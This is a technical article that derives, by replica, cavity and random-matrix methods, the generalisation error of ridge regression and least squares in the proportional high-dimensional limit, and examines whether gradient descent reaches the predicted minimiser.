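# Replica predictions of generalisation error in high-dimensional regression, and whether gradient descent reaches the predicted optima

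## The question and the setting

The generalisation error of a fitted model is its expected error on new data. Statisticians usually bound it or estimate it from held-out samples. For a family of regression problems with random data, physicists can calculate it in advance, and the answer becomes exact when samples and parameters are both very numerous. They use the replica and cavity methods, which came out of work on disordered magnets in the 1970s and 1980s. The calculation gives the error of the best-fitting parameters, or the smallest error any estimator could have, but it does not involve an algorithm. In practice, people usually find the parameters by gradient descent, which starts from initial values and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the training loss. Researchers have to work out for each problem whether gradient descent reaches the predicted optimum and how long it takes.

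### Linear regression with a teacher

Linear regression is the simplest case. Each of n samples consists of an input x, a list of d numbers, and a label y. The model predicts the label as a weighted sum x·w, and fitting it means choosing the d weights in w. The usual choice minimises a training loss,

L(w) = ½ Σ (y − x·w)² + ½ λ|w|²,

where the sum runs over the samples and the penalty λ discourages large weights. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and with λ > 0 it is ridge regression. The weights ŵ with the smallest loss are the empirical risk minimiser.

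Nobody can calculate the generalisation error of ŵ without assuming something about where the labels come from. The teacher-student model supplies the assumption. As Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, describe it, a teacher draws hidden weights w* from a probability distribution, generates the labels with them, and hands the data to a student along with full or partial knowledge of the distributions involved. The student must recover w*. Here the labels are y = x·w* plus noise of variance σ². The inputs have independent entries of mean zero and variance 1/d, and the squared teacher weights average 1, so that x·w* has variance 1 whatever the dimension. The student's error on a new sample then has two parts, the noise and the effect of wrong weights:

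generalisation error = σ² + q, with q = |ŵ − w*|²/d.

The second part, q, is the excess error. It equals 1 when all the student's weights are zero and 0 when the student recovers the teacher exactly.

This setting is artificial. Zdeborová and Krzakala acknowledge that traditional statistics would not assume knowledge of the process that generated the data, and that much of the field is the search for a good model of that process. They accept the assumption because it makes exact answers possible.

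A student who knows the distributions of the teacher and the noise can reach the lowest achievable error. Under squared error, the best estimate is the posterior mean, the average of all candidate weight vectors, each weighted by its probability given the data. This is a standard result, restated in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017). The error of this estimate is the Bayes-optimal error. Minimising a convenient loss instead generally gives a higher error, and the gap can be small or large.

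### Why the classical theory fails

Classical statistics keeps d fixed and lets n grow. Here X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and α = n/d. When α is very large, XᵀX is close to α times the identity matrix, so the data constrain every direction in weight space about equally, and the excess error of least squares is about σ²/α.

The classical approximation fails when n is comparable to d. The eigenvalues of XᵀX, which measure how much data each direction receives, then spread out between (√α − 1)² and (√α + 1)². Krogh and Hertz used this formula in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, one of the first studies of this model. With four samples per parameter (α = 4), the eigenvalues range from 1 to 9, whereas the classical approximation sets them all to 4. In the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, the noise in the fitted weights therefore has four times the variance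 given by the classical formula. Collecting more data does not reduce this discrepancy if the number of parameters grows in proportion.

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no labels, with 4,000 samples and 800 features. Textbook advice treats five or ten samples per feature as reasonably safe. Over 10,000 redraws of the data, the estimated coefficients of features with no real effect had a standard deviation of about 4.75, compared with a classical value of 2.66. Significance tests at the 5% level gave false positives 10.77% of the time, and tests at the 0.01% level gave them more than thirteen times too often. In a related simulation, the estimated coefficients of features that did have an effect were about one and a half times too large. The paper's theory,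 which holds the ratio of features to samples fixed, predicts a factor of 1.499.

Other standard results also fail. *Asymptotics For High Dimensional Regression M-Estimates* (2016) notes that in linear models maximum likelihood is no longer optimal, the residuals no longer give reliable information about the noise, and the bootstrap (estimating uncertainty by resampling the data) fails. In logistic regression the maximum-likelihood estimate may not exist, as *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis-Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept* (2026) points out. The classical theory still holds as a limiting case. *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017) derives the extra variance at a fixed ratio of features to samples and recovers the classical value as that ratio goes to zero.

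The replacement is the proportional limit, in which n and d both go to infinity while α = n/d stays fixed. The error becomes simpler to describe in this limit because quantities such as q are self-averaging, which means that the probability of a noticeable deviation from the mean goes to zero as d grows. Almost every dataset then gives the same excess error, so there is a single number to predict for each α, σ² and λ. One simulation with a few thousand parameters is therefore often enough to test a prediction.

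### A temperature sent to zero

A physicist who studies a material at a given temperature assigns each configuration a probability proportional to e^(−β × energy), where β is the inverse of the temperature. The sum of these factors over all configurations is the partition function. To carry the idea over to regression, take the weights as the configuration and the training loss as the energy:

Z(β) = ∫ e^(−βL(w)) dw.

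Z sums over all possible weight vectors, counting each one less the higher its loss. At high temperature, poor fits count almost as much as good ones. As the temperature falls, only weight vectors with nearly the smallest loss still contribute.

In ridge regression, for example, the loss is quadratic with its minimum at ŵ, so the corresponding probability distribution over weights, the Gibbs distribution, is a Gaussian centred on ŵ with covariance (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹/β. As β goes to infinity, this distribution shrinks to the single point ŵ, and −(1/β) log Z tends to the smallest loss, L(ŵ). The smallest loss can therefore be calculated from the integral Z, without searching for the minimum.

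*Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) shows how to obtain the generalisation error from the same integral. If we add h times the generalisation error to the loss inside Z, the derivative of −(1/β) log Z with respect to h, at h = 0, is the average generalisation error over the Gibbs distribution. At zero temperature, that average is the error of ŵ itself. The remaining step, averaging log Z over random datasets, is the hard one, and the replica method does it using several copies of the system. The method is not rigorous in general, though proofs have confirmed its predictions in a range of settings, as *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes.

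Z depends on the loss and the data, but not on an algorithm's starting point, step size or stopping time. If the loss has a single minimiser ŵ, these choices don't affect the error of any algorithm that converges to it. If many weight vectors share the smallest loss, the zero-temperature average counts them by volume, and an algorithm may tend to reach an untypical kind. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, report that this happens in shallow networks that classify random patterns, where efficient algorithms don't find the most numerous kind of perfect solution. Numerical evidence suggests that the algorithms end up in unusual regions where perfect solutions lie close together.

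### From spin glasses to statistics

Gabrié and colleagues trace the modern link between statistical physics and neural networks to John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory. A few years later, Elizabeth Gardner applied the replica method to the perceptron, a unit that outputs the sign of a weighted sum. She calculated the volume of weights that reproduce a given number of random labels. For continuous weights, this volume vanishes at two labels per weight. Marc Mézard and Werner Krauth did a similar calculation for weights restricted to +1 or −1 and found a limit of about 0.83 labels per weight. Random labels follow no rule, so these calculations did not address generalisation. Gardner and Bernard Derrida studied labels that do follow a rule in a 1989 paper, "Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks", and Barbier and colleagues credit them with introducing the teacher-student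 perceptron. In lecture slides, Florent Krzakala also credits the idea to Carnevali and Patarnello (1987) and Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989).

In *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989), Mézard rederived Gardner's result using the cavity method instead of replicas, which he thought made the physical content of the result's main assumption clearer. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) treated a perceptron that learns from noisy examples of a reference perceptron, at zero and at positive temperature. For ±1 weights, replica calculations gave a sudden jump to perfect learning at about 1.249 samples per weight. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992) gave a general reason to hold α fixed, which is that the number of examples should generally grow in proportion to the number of weights for the error to fall by a finite amount in a large network.

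Krogh and Hertz did the earlier work closest to the question here. They observed that existing work dealt only with networks after training, and they solved for a linear student's error as a function of training time. Their sequel, *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise* (1992), extended the analysis to noisy examples.

The field peaked in the early 1990s. According to *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019), it had rather little influence on machine learning researchers because they wanted guarantees that hold for any distribution of inputs. Interest later revived among statisticians and mathematicians. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes how genome sequencing and similar technologies produced datasets with thousands or millions of features, so statisticians had to develop a theory for such data, partly with ideas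 from physics. Mathematicians meanwhile began to prove the old formulas. Barbier and colleagues did so for the Bayes-optimal error of a broad class of models that includes the perceptron. Researchers now apply the same zero-temperature calculation to newer subjects, such as the attention heads of language models in *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) and training on deliberately hard examples in *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026).

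### Gradient descent and the meaning of "reach"

Gradient descent repeats one update,

w ← w − η∇L(w), with ∇L(w) = −Xᵀ(y − Xw) + λw,

where η is the step size. Letting the steps become infinitely small turns the update into a differential equation, dw/dt = −∇L(w), called gradient flow; k steps of size η correspond roughly to a time t = ηk. Stochastic gradient descent replaces the full gradient by an estimate from one randomly chosen sample or a small batch. The early physics literature mostly treated the online version, which uses each sample once and which a few differential equations describe. Repeated passes over the same data require the heavier equations of dynamical mean-field theory. Gabrié and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the behaviour of such algorithms in non-convex problems was "only minimally understood".

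The claim that gradient descent "reaches the optimum" can mean three things, and a result about one can be mistaken for a result about another.

Reaching the predicted optimum can mean that gradient descent reaches the minimiser ŵ, in the sense that |w − ŵ|²/d goes to zero. This criterion concerns optimisation and does not refer to the teacher.

Reaching the predicted optimum can also mean that the excess error of the trained weights equals the value calculated for ŵ. This follows from reaching the minimiser if the minimiser is unique and the prediction is correct, but a low training loss does not guarantee it. Krogh and Hertz give an example with no noise, no penalty and fewer samples than parameters. Gradient flow from zero weights ends at q = 1 − α, while from random initial weights of variance v it ends at q = (1 + v)(1 − α). Both runs fit the data perfectly, yet with α = ½ and v = 1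 the excess errors are ½ and 1, so the second student does no better than one whose weights are all zero. Simulations usually test whether the errors match. *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine* (2026) compares a replica prediction with gradient descent on a small two-layer network. The match was excellent, although no theorem guaranteed the simple form of the prediction. Such a match supports the formula, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm found the minimiser itself, since different weights can have the same error.

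The most demanding meaning is reaching the Bayes-optimal error, which also requires a loss suited to the teacher. If the teacher weights and the noise are both Gaussian, the minimiser of ridge regression with λ = σ² is the posterior mean, so an algorithm that reaches the minimiser also attains the Bayes-optimal error. If most teacher weights are exactly zero, even the exact ridge minimiser misses the Bayes-optimal error. In some problems, no known efficient algorithm attains the Bayes-optimal error over a range of α called the hard phase.

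The number of steps gradient descent needs also matters. In linear regression from a zero start, the slowest direction that the data constrain relaxes in a time of about 1/((√α − 1)² + λ), as Krogh and Hertz calculated. Neither this time nor the largest eigenvalue, which limits the step size, depends on the dimension d. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy therefore stays fixed as d grows, although it becomes very large near α = 1 if there is no penalty. In other problems, random initial weights typically have an overlap of only about 1/√d with the teacher. Where the loss gives no other information about the right direction, gradient descent must first amplify that overlap, so the number of steps grows with d, at least logarithmically.

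The order in which training time and d go to infinity affects which theory applies. Dynamical mean-field theory usually fixes the training time and then sends d to infinity. A replica calculation for the minimiser corresponds to the opposite order, with training complete before d grows. The two orders give the same error for ridge regression, but they may give different errors when escaping the starting point takes longer and longer as d increases.

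## Ridge regression: deriving the predicted error

Ridge regression is a good test of the replica method because its minimiser has an explicit formula, ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, so we can also calculate its error without replicas. We derive the error first with replicas, then with the cavity method, and then with random-matrix theory. All three results agree, but only the random-matrix calculation is a proof.

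The answer consists of two equations. One fixes the response g, which is the average diagonal entry of (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹. It measures how far a fitted weight moves when a small constant force acts on it:

g = 1/(λ + α/(1 + g)).

The other gives the excess error:

q = g²[λ² + α(q + σ²)/(1 + g)²].

The equation for g is a quadratic with one positive root, and the equation for q is linear in q, so both take a few lines to solve.

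### The replica calculation

The steps below follow *Large deviations for linear regressions* (Bartolucci, Caccioli and colleagues, 2026), whose supplement contains the full calculation for noise of variance 1. The goal is to average log Z, the logarithm of the partition function, over random datasets. E[·] denotes this average.

The logarithm makes the average hard, whereas powers of Z are easy to average. When k is small, Zᵏ = e^(k log Z) is close to 1 + k log Z, which gives the identity

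E[log Z] = lim (1/k) log E[Zᵏ] as k → 0.

The replica trick is to calculate E[Zᵏ] for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then to let k go to 0 in the resulting formula. For whole k, the power is an integral over k copies of the weights, called replicas, which all share the same data:

Zᵏ = ∫ dw₁ … dw_k exp(−β Σₐ L(wₐ)).

Now take the average over the data. On a given sample, copy a has the residual rₐ = y − x·wₐ, which equals the noise minus x·(wₐ − w*). If the weights stay fixed while the input and the noise vary, and both are Gaussian, the k residuals are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

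E[rₐ r_b] = σ² + Qₐb, where Qₐb = (wₐ − w*)·(w_b − w*)/d.

The numbers Qₐb are the overlaps, the order parameters of this problem. The diagonal entry Qₐₐ is the excess error of copy a. One sample contributes a standard Gaussian integral,

E[exp(−½β Σₐ rₐ²)] = det(I + β(Q + σ²J))^(−1/2),

where J is the k × k matrix of ones. The samples are independent, so all n of them together contribute the n-th power of this factor. The random data have now disappeared, and the fit to the data depends on the k weight vectors only through the small matrix Q.

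To evaluate the remaining integral over the weights, physicists change variables from the weights to Q and enforce the definition of each overlap with an extra variable, much like a Lagrange multiplier. The weight integral then separates into d integrals of the same form, one per weight. The exponent is proportional to d, so for large d the integral over Q and the extra variables concentrates at a stationary point of the exponent (the saddle-point method).

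To find the stationary point, one has to guess the form of Q. Replica symmetry is the guess that all pairs of copies have the same overlap:

Qₐb = q for a ≠ b, and Qₐₐ = q + g/β.

The gap between the two values shrinks like 1/β because all copies settle on the same minimiser as the temperature falls. With this form, the matrix in the determinant has k − 1 eigenvalues equal to 1 + g and one equal to 1 + g + kβ(q + σ²). To first order in k, the logarithm of the determinant is

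k[log(1 + g) + β(q + σ²)/(1 + g)].

Dividing by k and letting k go to 0 gives the average of log Z. Dividing by β as well and letting the temperature go to 0 removes the term log(1 + g). What is left is the smallest loss per parameter, as the stationary value of

f = α(q + σ²)/(2(1 + g)) + ½Bg − ½Aq + E min over w of [½A(w − w*)² − √B z(w − w*) + ½λw²].

Here A and B are the extra variables that enforced the overlaps, z is a standard Gaussian number, and w and w* now stand for a single student weight and a single teacher weight. Setting the derivatives with respect to q and g to zero gives

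A = α/(1 + g) and B = α(q + σ²)/(1 + g)².

Minimising over one weight gives w − w* = (√B z − λw*)/(A + λ). Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero then gives g = 1/(A + λ), and setting the derivative with respect to A to zero makes q the mean square of w − w*. Substituting A and B gives the two equations at the start of the section.

The high-dimensional fit therefore behaves like d separate fits of one weight each. In each fit, the data pull the weight towards its true value with strength A, the penalty pulls it towards zero, and a random force of variance B disturbs it. The strength A is α/(1 + g), whereas in classical statistics it would be α.

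### The steps that lack a proof

The best-known gap in the derivation is the continuation from whole k to k = 0, because a function's values at 1, 2, 3 and so on don't determine its values elsewhere. Adding sin(πk) to log E[Zᵏ], for example, would change nothing at those points but would raise the answer for E[log Z] by π. A condition on how fast E[Zᵏ] grows with k could exclude such terms, but the calculation doesn't check that one holds.

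The derivation also takes the limits in the wrong order. The identity for E[log Z] holds when k goes to 0 at fixed d, before d grows, whereas the saddle-point method needs d to grow first, at fixed k. The temperature has the same problem, since the minimiser for a given dataset is a zero-temperature limit at fixed d. Bordelon, Shan and colleagues attach a "Bad Math Warning" to this point in their tutorial *Replica Method for the Machine Learning Theorist*, which uses ridge regression as its first example, and say that practitioners take the limits in whichever order is convenient.

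The saddle point poses a further difficulty. A symmetric matrix with k rows has k(k − 1)/2 distinct off-diagonal entries, which is negative for k between 0 and 1, so the usual rule of picking the largest contribution to the integral no longer makes obvious sense. In practice, one takes the stationary point with the assumed symmetry.

Replica symmetry is an assumption that fails in some harder problems, but for ridge regression one can check it directly. Each copy is a draw from the Gibbs distribution, so it equals ŵ plus an independent Gaussian vector with covariance (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹/β. In high dimension these Gaussian vectors are nearly orthogonal to one another and to ŵ − w*. Two different copies therefore have overlap |ŵ − w*|²/d, which is q, and a copy's overlap with itself is larger by g/β. *Strong replica symmetry for high-dimensional disordered log-concave Gibbs measures* (2020) proves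 that overlaps concentrate in this way for a broad class of distributions whose logarithm is concave. A convex training loss gives a distribution of this kind.

The weak points here are therefore the continuation in k and the exchange of limits, not replica symmetry. The easiest way to settle them is to derive the answer another way.

### The cavity argument

The cavity method works directly with the minimiser, without copies or a partition function. Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, present it as a shorter and more intuitive way to derive several replica results, including those for kernel ridge regression, which is more general than the problem here. They add one sample, then one weight, and work out how the rest of the system responds each time.

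Start with the sample. Let ŵ₋ be the ridge solution for all samples except one, and let M₋ be the matrix XᵀX + λI computed without that sample. Now add the missing sample (x, y). At the new minimum ŵ, the gradient of the old loss must balance the pull of the new sample:

M₋(ŵ − ŵ₋) = x r, where r = y − x·ŵ.

Here r is the training residual of the new sample. Multiplying by M₋⁻¹ and then taking the product with x gives

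x·ŵ − x·ŵ₋ = (xᵀM₋⁻¹x) r.

The left side is the difference between the left-out residual r₋ = y − x·ŵ₋ and the training residual r. Therefore

r = r₋/(1 + xᵀM₋⁻¹x).

This is exact for any dataset. The only approximation comes next. The input x is independent of M₋ and its entries have variance 1/d, so xᵀM₋⁻¹x is close to the trace of M₋⁻¹ divided by d. Its fluctuations are of order 1/√d. One sample among n barely changes the trace, so the value is g, and

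r = r₋/(1 + g).

Fitting a sample thus divides its residual by 1 + g, which is the same for every sample. Because ŵ₋ was fitted without the sample, the variance of the left-out residual is the generalisation error q + σ². The training error, the mean squared training residual, is then (q + σ²)/(1 + g)². Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, prove a formula of this form as a special case of a theorem on convex losses with Gaussian inputs.

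Next, single out one weight, with teacher value w*ⱼ and error u = ŵⱼ − w*ⱼ. At the minimum the gradient for this weight vanishes, which means

Σ xⱼ r = λ(w*ⱼ + u),

where the sum runs over the samples. Suppose first that the student already knows w*ⱼ, so that u = 0. The residuals then don't depend on the entries xⱼ, and the sum is a Gaussian number F with mean zero. It has n terms, each with variance 1/d times the training error, so the variance of F is α(q + σ²)/(1 + g)².

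Now allow an error u. It acts on each sample like a shift of the label by −xⱼu. By the result for one sample, a training residual changes by only 1/(1 + g) of a shift in its own label. The effects of one sample's shift on the other residuals have random signs and cancel in the sum. Since the squares of xⱼ add up to α, the sum changes by −αu/(1 + g), and the condition for the minimum becomes

F − αu/(1 + g) = λ(w*ⱼ + u).

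Solving for u gives u = g(F − λw*ⱼ), where g = 1/(λ + α/(1 + g)). The factor g is also how strongly this weight responds to a small extra force. Averaging u² over the weights gives the equation for q. The replica calculation has the same one-weight problem, with √B z in place of F.

Clark and Sompolinsky point out that a more naive average fails because it treats the residuals as independent of the inputs that multiply them in the gradient, when the residuals depend on those inputs. Leaving out a sample or a weight creates the needed independence, and the response then accounts for the effect of adding it back.

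The cavity argument is still informal where it discards small terms, but each term is explicit, so one can try to bound it. *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators* (2013) attempts this for a wider class of losses, for which the update after adding a sample is itself approximate. Recent proofs use the same step. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) replaces the random matrix (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ with a fixed one in which the number of samples n is divided by 1 + κ. For the inputs used here, κ is g.

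The result for one sample also lets someone with real data estimate the generalisation error without held-out data. They don't know w* or σ², but they can compute g from the inputs and multiply the training error by (1 + g)². This is a shortcut to leave-one-out cross-validation, which refits the model n times and averages the squared left-out residuals. *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error using leave-one-out cross validation* (2020) proves, under its assumptions, that the mean squared difference between the leave-one-out average and the fitted model's true error is at most a constant divided by n, even when d is comparable to n.

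### The random-matrix calculation

Inserting y = Xw* + ε, where ε is the list of noise values, into the formula for ŵ splits the error into two parts:

ŵ − w* = −λ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹w* + (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀε.

*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) uses the same split to check its own, more general equations. The first part is shrinkage, which the penalty causes, and the second is fitted noise. Along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue μ, they contribute λ²/(μ + λ)² and σ²μ/(μ + λ)² to the expected squared error. With Gaussian inputs no direction in weight space is special, so the orientation of the teacher doesn't matter and

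q = average over the eigenvalues of (λ² + σ²μ)/(μ + λ)².

The Marchenko–Pastur theorem says how the eigenvalues are distributed in the proportional limit. They have density √((μ₊ − μ)(μ − μ₋))/(2πμ) between μ₋ = (√α − 1)² and μ₊ = (√α + 1)², and if α is below 1, a fraction 1 − α of them are exactly zero. The response g is the average of 1/(μ + λ), and for this distribution the integral gives the positive root of

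λg² + (λ + α − 1)g − 1 = 0.

Multiplying out g = 1/(λ + α/(1 + g)) gives the same quadratic.

Sollich (1994), in *Learning in large linear perceptrons and why the thermodynamic limit is relevant*, found a way to this result that avoids integrals over the density. He added the samples one at a time and used the matrix identity behind the cavity argument to track the change in the response. In the limit this gives a differential equation,

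∂g/∂α = (∂g/∂λ)/(1 + g),

which starts from g = 1/λ when there are no data. Its solution is the same g. Sollich also showed that the errors from all n steps add up to at most order 1/√d, so the response is the same for almost every dataset.

It remains to compare the two expressions for q. One can rewrite the average over eigenvalues as

q = σ²g + λ(λ − σ²)g₂,

where g₂ is the average of 1/(μ + λ)². This equals minus the derivative of g with respect to λ, and differentiating the quadratic gives g₂ = g²(1 + g)/(1 + λg²). The result is

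q = [λ²g²(1 + g) + σ²g(1 − λg)]/(1 + λg²).

Solving the replica and cavity equation for q, and using the equation for g to eliminate α, gives the same expression. The prediction is therefore correct for every α, noise level and positive penalty. This settles the doubts about k and the order of limits for ridge regression, though it doesn't justify those steps in general.

Bartolucci and colleagues applied the replica trick to a harder quantity, the full distribution of the smallest loss over datasets, including very rare ones. They tied the number of copies to the temperature by setting k = s/β, with s fixed. At zero temperature Zᵏ then becomes e^(−s × smallest loss), and its average describes this distribution. For a Gaussian teacher they also derived a formula for this average from the eigenvalues alone, and checked that its mean and its limit without a penalty agree with the replica result.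 In 1.1 million simulated ridge problems with 400 samples and 300 parameters, the distribution of the loss followed the replica curve into the tails, where a Gaussian approximation was visibly off.

### The best penalty

A larger penalty increases the shrinkage and reduces the fitted noise. The random-matrix formula shows where the balance lies. In a direction with eigenvalue μ, the derivative of the expected squared error with respect to λ is

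2μ(λ − σ²)/(μ + λ)³.

In every direction with μ > 0, the error falls as λ increases to σ² and rises beyond that. Directions with μ = 0 contain no data, and the penalty doesn't affect their error. The penalty λ = σ² is therefore best in every direction, and it doesn't depend on α. If the teacher weights had mean square v instead of 1, the best penalty would be σ²/v, so weaker signals need stronger penalties.

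At λ = σ² the term with g₂ vanishes and the excess error is simply

q = σ²g.

Advani and Ganguli (2016), in *Statistical mechanics of high-dimensional inference*, derived the optimal penalty by replicas and solved for the error:

q = ½[1 − α − σ² + √((α + σ² − 1)² + 4σ²)].

They checked the formula against the random-matrix average and against simulations. When the noise is weak, the formula has three regimes. With more samples than parameters, q is about σ²/(α − 1). With fewer, q stays near 1 − α however small the noise, because some directions have no data. At α = 1, q falls only in proportion to σ. The simulations used a few hundred samples and parameters, with α = 0.9, 1 and 1.1. Their results followed these three laws both when the teacher weights and noise were Gaussian and when they had the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution.

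If the teacher weights and the noise are Gaussian, no estimator of any kind can do better. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate w given the data is then proportional to

exp(−|y − Xw|²/(2σ²) − |w|²/2).

This is the Gibbs distribution of the ridge loss with λ = σ², at inverse temperature β = 1/σ². Because it is Gaussian, its mean, the Bayes-optimal estimate, is also its peak, the ridge solution ŵ. The posterior variance per weight is σ²g, which agrees with the formula for q. A student who drew one weight vector at random from the posterior would have an excess error of q + g/β, twice that of the mean.

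Advani and Ganguli state that ridge regression with the best penalty is optimal among all methods only in this Gaussian case. The error of ridge regression depends on the teacher and the noise only through their variances, so it does equally well for any other distributions with the same variances, though another method may then do better. In this sense, Gaussian signal and noise are the hardest combination for a given signal-to-noise ratio.

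In practice, σ² is rarely known, so people usually try several penalties and keep the one with the lowest leave-one-out error. The error bound described above supports this method.

### A worked example

Take two samples per parameter, α = 2, and noise of variance σ² = 0.25. The best penalty is λ = 0.25, and the quadratic for the response is

0.25g² + 1.25g − 1 = 0,

with positive root g ≈ 0.702. The excess error is q = 0.25 × 0.702 ≈ 0.175, and the generalisation error is about 0.425. Since the student would have q = 1 with all weights at zero, the fit removes about 82% of the error that comes from not knowing the teacher. With a Gaussian teacher, nobody could remove more from the same data.

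The shrinkage factor 1/(1 + g) is 0.588, so a sample's training residual is about 59% of what it would be if the sample had been left out. The training error is 0.425 × 0.588² ≈ 0.147. This is below the noise variance of 0.25, so the student has fitted part of the noise. The data constrain each weight with strength α/(1 + g) ≈ 1.18, compared with the classical value of 2.

Solving the two equations for other penalties, with α and σ² unchanged, gives the following values.

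| Penalty λ | Response g | Excess error q | Generalisation error | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.981 | 0.241 | 0.491 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.193 | 0.443 | 0.130 |
| 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.175 | 0.425 | 0.147 |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.194 | 0.444 | 0.182 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.259 | 0.509 | 0.254 |

The training error rises steadily with the penalty, so it cannot be used to choose the best value. The excess error is fairly flat near its minimum, and a penalty wrong by a factor of two raises it by about 0.02. A penalty four times too large gives a higher excess error than a penalty close to zero.

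### Why gradient descent reaches the minimiser

For ridge regression the step from the optimum to gradient descent is short, because the loss is quadratic and the penalty makes it curve upwards in every direction. Under gradient flow, the distance to the minimiser obeys

d(w − ŵ)/dt = −(XᵀX + λI)(w − ŵ).

XᵀX has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of XᵀX + λI is at least λ. Each component of w − ŵ therefore decays at least as fast as e^(−λt), and

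|w(t) − ŵ| ≤ e^(−λt) |w(0) − ŵ|.

The ridge objective has one minimum and no flat direction in which gradient descent could stall. The bound holds for every dataset and starting point, and doesn't require random inputs or a teacher.

The bound also doesn't contain the dimension d, so the order in which training time and d go to infinity doesn't matter for ridge regression, provided that the starting weights have a bounded mean square.

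When α is below 1, some directions contain no data, and the part of a random start along those directions decays at exactly the rate λ, so the bound can't be improved in general. With more samples than parameters, the data add curvature in every direction. In the worked example, the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX is about 0.17, which raises the slowest rate from the guaranteed 0.25 to about 0.42.

Actual gradient descent takes steps of finite size η. Each step multiplies the component of the difference from ŵ along an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue μ by 1 − η(μ + λ), so the algorithm converges if η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX + λI. In the example, that eigenvalue is about 6.08, so η must be below about 0.33. With η = 0.31, each step shortens the distance to ŵ by at least about 12%, and about 27 steps reduce the squared distance by a factor of a thousand.

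### How many parameters are enough

The equations for g and q are exact only for infinite d. Sollich calculated the leading correction for finite d, partly to answer what he described as a widespread suspicion outside physics that such methods need systems of around 10²³ components.

The correction to the average response is

g²(1 − λg)/(1 + λg²)², divided by d.

Sollich assumed that the response can be expanded in powers of 1/d, as it can in the exactly solvable case without a penalty, and reported simulations that support the analysis. In the worked example the correction is 0.32/d, so even with only 100 parameters it changes g and the average excess error by less than half a percent.

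Sollich defined a critical size, at which the correction to the error would be as large as the limiting value. The relative error of the limiting formula is then roughly the critical size divided by d. Whatever the penalty and the noise, the critical size is at most (3α + 1)/(α(α − 1)) for α above 1 and at most 1/(1 − α) for α below 1. At α = 2 the bound is 3.5, so 350 parameters are enough for 1% accuracy even in the least favourable case. The bound stays below 5 for α under 0.8 or over 1.72, but it grows near α = 1. At α = 1.1 it is 39, so guaranteeing 1% accuracy would take almost 4,000 parameters. A penalty λ above 2 removes this problem by keeping the critical size below one third.

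These figures describe the error averaged over many datasets. The error on a single dataset scatters around that average, with a standard deviation that shrinks only as 1/√d. With a Gaussian teacher and λ = σ², the error vector ŵ − w* has the posterior covariance, so the variance of the excess error is 2σ⁴g₂/d. In the worked example, the standard deviation is about 1.74/√d of the mean, or 17% for 100 parameters and 5.5% for 1,000. Comparing the formula with a small simulation therefore requires averaging over repeated runs. Bartolucci and colleagues did so with 400 samples and found excellent agreement between the predicted and simulated excess error for ridge regression.

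Finite size also slows gradient descent slightly, though the rate never falls below λ. Sollich found that the eigenvalues of XᵀX spread a little beyond the limits μ₋ and μ₊ when d is finite. The smallest eigenvalue is then lower than the theory for infinite d predicts.

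## Least squares without a penalty

Setting λ = 0 turns ridge regression into ordinary least squares. Without the penalty, neither a unique minimiser nor a minimum speed of convergence is guaranteed. With more samples than parameters, the minimiser is still unique, but gradient descent can take a very long time to reach it. With fewer samples than parameters, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the one gradient descent finds depends on where it starts.

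### The error as the penalty goes to zero

The excess error of ridge regression is the average of (λ² + σ²μ)/(μ + λ)² over the eigenvalues μ of XᵀX. As λ goes to 0, a direction with μ > 0 contributes σ²/μ from fitted noise. A direction with μ = 0 contributes 1, because the data contain no information about it and the fitted weights have no component there.

For α above 1 every eigenvalue is positive, and the average of 1/μ is the response g. At λ = 0 its equation reads g = (1 + g)/α, so g = 1/(α − 1) and

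q = σ²/(α − 1) for α > 1.

For α below 1 a fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues are zero, and the error is

q = (1 − α) + σ²α/(1 − α) for α < 1.

The noise term in the second formula follows from adding samples one at a time, as Nakkiran (2019) shows in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*. Suppose the student already fits n samples exactly and a new one is added. To fit it while still fitting the others exactly, the student can only change its weights in directions orthogonal to all the old inputs. The new input has a squared length of about 1, of which a fraction 1 − α lies in those directions. Removing a residual r therefore takes a weight change of squared length r²/(1 − α).

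Now let F be the excess error from fitted noise when σ² = 1. The noise in the new residual has variance 1 + F, since it combines the new label's noise with the effect of the noise fitted so far. The change is orthogonal to the earlier fitted noise, so the squared lengths add. Each sample raises α by 1/d and F by (1 + F)/((1 − α)d), which gives

dF/dα = (1 + F)/(1 − α), with solution F = α/(1 − α).

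As the penalty shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest |w|. A very small penalty has little effect on how closely the solution fits the data, but it still favours the shortest weight vector among those that fit perfectly.

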